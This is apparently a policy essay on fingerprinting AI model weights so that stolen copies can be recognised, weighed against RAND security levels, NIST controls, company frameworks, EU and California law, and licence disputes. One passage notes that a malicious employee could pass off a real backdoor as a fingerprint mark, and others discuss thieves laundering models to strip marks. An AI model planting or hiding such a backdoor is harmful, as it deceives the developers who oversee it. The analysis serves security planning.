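The closest measure to fingerprinting in RAND's report is a honeypot. The company puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to visit, and gets an alert if anyone opens the copy. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 and asks for better ones at SL4, but adds that many experts consider them ineffective. A honeypot can alert the company on the day of the break-in, which a fingerprint can't do, but a thief who already knows where the real weights are won't open the fake copy.

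The omission of fingerprints doesn't mean that either group considered and rejected them. RAND says that planning for the aftermath of a theft is important but outside the scope of its report. The SL5 draft leaves out many measures that don't need years of preparation, and a developer can add a fingerprint much faster than it can put up a shielded building. In a passage about assessing suppliers, the draft reproduces official advice to search public sources for signs of stolen information, but it doesn't explain how to recognise a stolen model.

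The SL5 draft adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, and one control in that catalogue fits fingerprints well. The control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting*, has organisations embed data or capabilities in their systems "to determine if organizational data has been exfiltrated or improperly removed". A simple version is to add false names and email addresses to a customer database. If mail arrives at one of those addresses, someone has taken the database.

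NIST's full text also suggests hiding data in files so that the organisation can find them later in public sources, or adding software that "calls home" from wherever the file ends up. A plain file of weights contains only numbers, so it can't call home. A fingerprint is therefore like the false email address, because the developer has to wait for a sign of it.

Thiergart and colleagues don't select the tainting control. NIST also leaves it out of its standard baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so a company that follows those baselines would have the control only if it chose to add it.

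### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Several AI companies publish frameworks that tie their security to how dangerous their models become. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, criticised two of the frameworks in force in 2025 for promising too little. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies revise their frameworks from time to time.

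Anthropic's 2024 framework included "laying traps for potential attackers" among its measures for more dangerous models, a phrase that could cover honeypots. None of the three companies' frameworks from that period appears to require a fingerprint in the weights.

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories decide which attackers they need to defend against and protect their unreleased weights accordingly. The code mentions watermarks as a possible aid to monitoring a released model's inputs and outputs, which is different from recognising a stolen model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the methods.

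A fingerprint match would create different reporting duties in Europe and California. Under the European code, a company that learns of a serious breach, including the theft of weights, should send the authorities an initial report within five days. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a match revealed a year-old theft that had harmed nobody, the developer would have to tell the European authorities but perhaps not the Californian ones.

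SB 53 could also make a developer's claim to have marked its weights more believable to thieves, who usually can't tell whether such a claim is true. The law prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they carry out their published frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so falsely listing fingerprinting in a framework would be a legal risk. A developer that does fingerprint its weights could list the practice without describing the method. The added credibility is probably modest, because $1 million is a small sum for a frontier developer.

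### What credit for fingerprints would reward

Brown, Rivera and colleagues called forensic watermarks cheap and effective. They are certainly cheap, since training a model to answer a few secret questions costs very little compared with the tens of billions of dollars needed for the full-scale SL5 data centres that Nevo proposes. Nevo's proposals range from tamper-resistant chips to mock attacks by intelligence agencies, but they don't include fingerprints.

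A fingerprint might also reveal a theft that security monitoring missed. RAND says the most sophisticated intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of never became public. AI data centres may be especially hard to monitor. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring that works on ordinary company networks may be infeasible at AI's data volumes.

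How often this second chance would help depends on the thief. In the earlier invented examples, a state's copy had a 20% chance of surfacing and its fingerprint had a 30% chance of surviving, so a fingerprint would reveal 6% of the state thefts that the alarms missed. The figure was 60% for an insider who publishes the weights anonymously, although a developer would often recognise an unaltered file without a fingerprint.

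RAND's method could even take deterrence into account. At SL3, companies tell employees that access to the weights is monitored, partly to discourage theft. RAND's estimates of an attacker's chance of success also consider whether the attacker would accept the risks. If fingerprints deterred enough thieves, those estimates would fall.

Suppose a leading state service has a 70% chance of getting help from an insider by bribery or persuasion. Fingerprints would have to deter more than one attempt in seven to bring that below 60%, the next step down on RAND's scale, and five in seven to bring it down to 20%, where RAND no longer counts the attack as feasible.

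### Why credit could backfire

The main objection to counting fingerprinting toward a security level is that a fingerprint is useful only after someone has stolen the weights. A company could fingerprint every model perfectly and still let an amateur download the weights.

Auditors would also struggle to judge a fingerprint. They would need its secret questions and a copy of the model, and they would have to attack the fingerprint as hard as a state would. Ordinary retraining is a poor substitute for such an attack, since fingerprints that survive it can still fail against someone who is trying to remove them. The result may also become outdated if researchers publish a new attack.

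An inserted mark can also interfere with other security work. Like a backdoor, it makes the model give a trained reply to a hidden trigger. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen incoming data for attempts to plant backdoors. Staff who search the finished model for backdoors might report the mark unless someone tells them about it, but then more people know the secret. A malicious employee could also pass off a real backdoor as one of the company's marks. Intrinsic fingerprints avoid these problems.

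Giving credit for fingerprinting could also lead companies to drop stronger measures. Nevo argues that fierce competition discourages AI companies from investing in security, because a company that spends heavily on it falls behind rivals that don't. A company under that pressure would look for the cheapest measures that count. Suppose a standard lists ten measures and requires any eight. If fingerprinting were added as an eleventh and the standard still required eight, a company could adopt it and drop one of the others, probably the most expensive, perhaps the isolated network.

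Under RAND's levels, strong protection against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. But a government or customer might prefer a simple checklist. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST was taking comments until 25 September 2026 on draft guidance for securing AI data centres, which could end up in federal purchasing rules. If a list like that counted fingerprinting the same as a limit on outgoing data, companies would have a financial reason to choose fingerprinting.

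### A place in the incident plan

The most sensible compromise is to treat fingerprinting as part of detecting and responding to theft, but not to count it toward a company's security level. RAND already asks for a log of access to the weights at SL1, and for a funded response plan and reports to law enforcement at SL2. Fingerprints would give the people who carry out that plan another way to detect a theft.

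The company would mark its models early in development, publish a dated hash of the test, and store the secret questions well away from the weights. Staff would then check new public models periodically. The company would also specify in its plan who confirms a match and who contacts the authorities.

A security level that counts fingerprinting should also specify how long to keep access logs. If a stolen model surfaces after three years and the company deletes its logs after one, a match will show that somebody took the model, but the best evidence of who took it will be gone. Keeping logs longer might help attribution more than improving the fingerprint would.

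An auditor could test this kind of programme without learning the secret questions. For example, the company could give the auditor a marked copy of one of its smaller models. The auditor would retrain it slightly, put it online under another name alongside several unrelated models, and see whether the company's staff could identify it. This would test the staff and the procedure as well as the mark, but it wouldn't show how well the mark would hold up against a state attacker.

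Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 design would make per-copy marks easier to use. It keeps the weights in a few enclaves and lets a full copy move between them only on encrypted physical media, so the developer could mark each copy before it travels. If a stolen model later surfaced, a surviving mark would show which building's copy it came from. This wouldn't work for buildings training one model together, since they would need identical weights.

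A company that did all this would have the same security level as before, because an attacker's chance of copying the file would be almost unchanged.

### Why licence disputes suit fingerprints better

In a typical licence dispute, the original model is already public, so its developer doesn't have to prove a break-in. The developer lets others use the model on certain conditions, such as giving credit or paying for commercial use, and suspects that someone has ignored them.

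The Llama3-V case shows how easy identification can be. In late May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, and said they had trained it for under $500. Other users noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, with some names changed. Its weights looked like MiniCPM's with a little random noise added.

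The most persuasive evidence was that Llama3-V could read characters on Chinese bamboo strips more than 2,000 years old, and made the same mistakes as the MiniCPM team's model. The team had trained its model to do this on images it had labelled itself and never published. The strips therefore served as a fingerprint, although nobody had planned them as one. Within about a week of Llama3-V's release, two of its developers had apologised and the model was offline.

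In that case anyone could download both models. The copiers had done little to hide the resemblance, their names were on the release, and reputational damage was enough to make them withdraw it. Investigators would have none of these advantages against a thief who stole unreleased weights for an intelligence service.

Larger companies are more likely to dispute an accusation of copying. In July 2025, the "Honest AGI Community" accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's AI laboratory replied that it had developed and trained the model itself. It acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had labelled that code as the licences required. No court or neutral tester appears to have settled the question. Outsiders can repeat the comparison between the two models because the weights are public, but the two sides still need to agree on what result would prove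 copying.

A match may also turn out to be innocent. In March 2026, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. A user spotted a reference to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the service's technical data. Cursor's staff confirmed that they had built on Kimi and admitted that they should have mentioned it, and Moonshot said that the use was authorised through a company that hosts its model. The model's origin was clear within days, which left only the question of what the agreement allowed, and lawyers can answer that by reading it. After a theft, investigators would still need to find out who took the file, and that may depend on information from a spy.

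If a licence dispute reaches court, the judge may be able to order the accused company to hand over its weights and training records. The owner's experts can then run a white-box check. An innocent company can clear itself by showing its records, as Upstage did in South Korea. Even without a court order, a company that sells a model may lose customers if it alters the model's answers to hide a fingerprint.

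Courts are less useful when the copier is abroad or has little money, and the law on who owns model weights is still unsettled.

The table compares the three kinds of thief at each of the four links between a theft and a consequence.

| Link | Commercial copier | Insider acting alone | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy surfaces | Very likely, since customers need access | Certain if the insider publishes it, unlikely if a new employer uses it privately | Unlikely |
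| The fingerprint survives | Often after light changes, less often after distillation | Often, because few individuals can afford heavy retraining | Doubtful, because a state can afford to launder the model |
| The match leads to someone | To the company offering the model, though it may have bought the weights from the thief | Only with a per-copy mark, access logs or a confession | Only with intelligence or evidence from the break-in |
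| A response follows | A lawsuit, lost customers or a public apology | Dismissal and perhaps prosecution | Possibly sanctions or an accusation, often neither |
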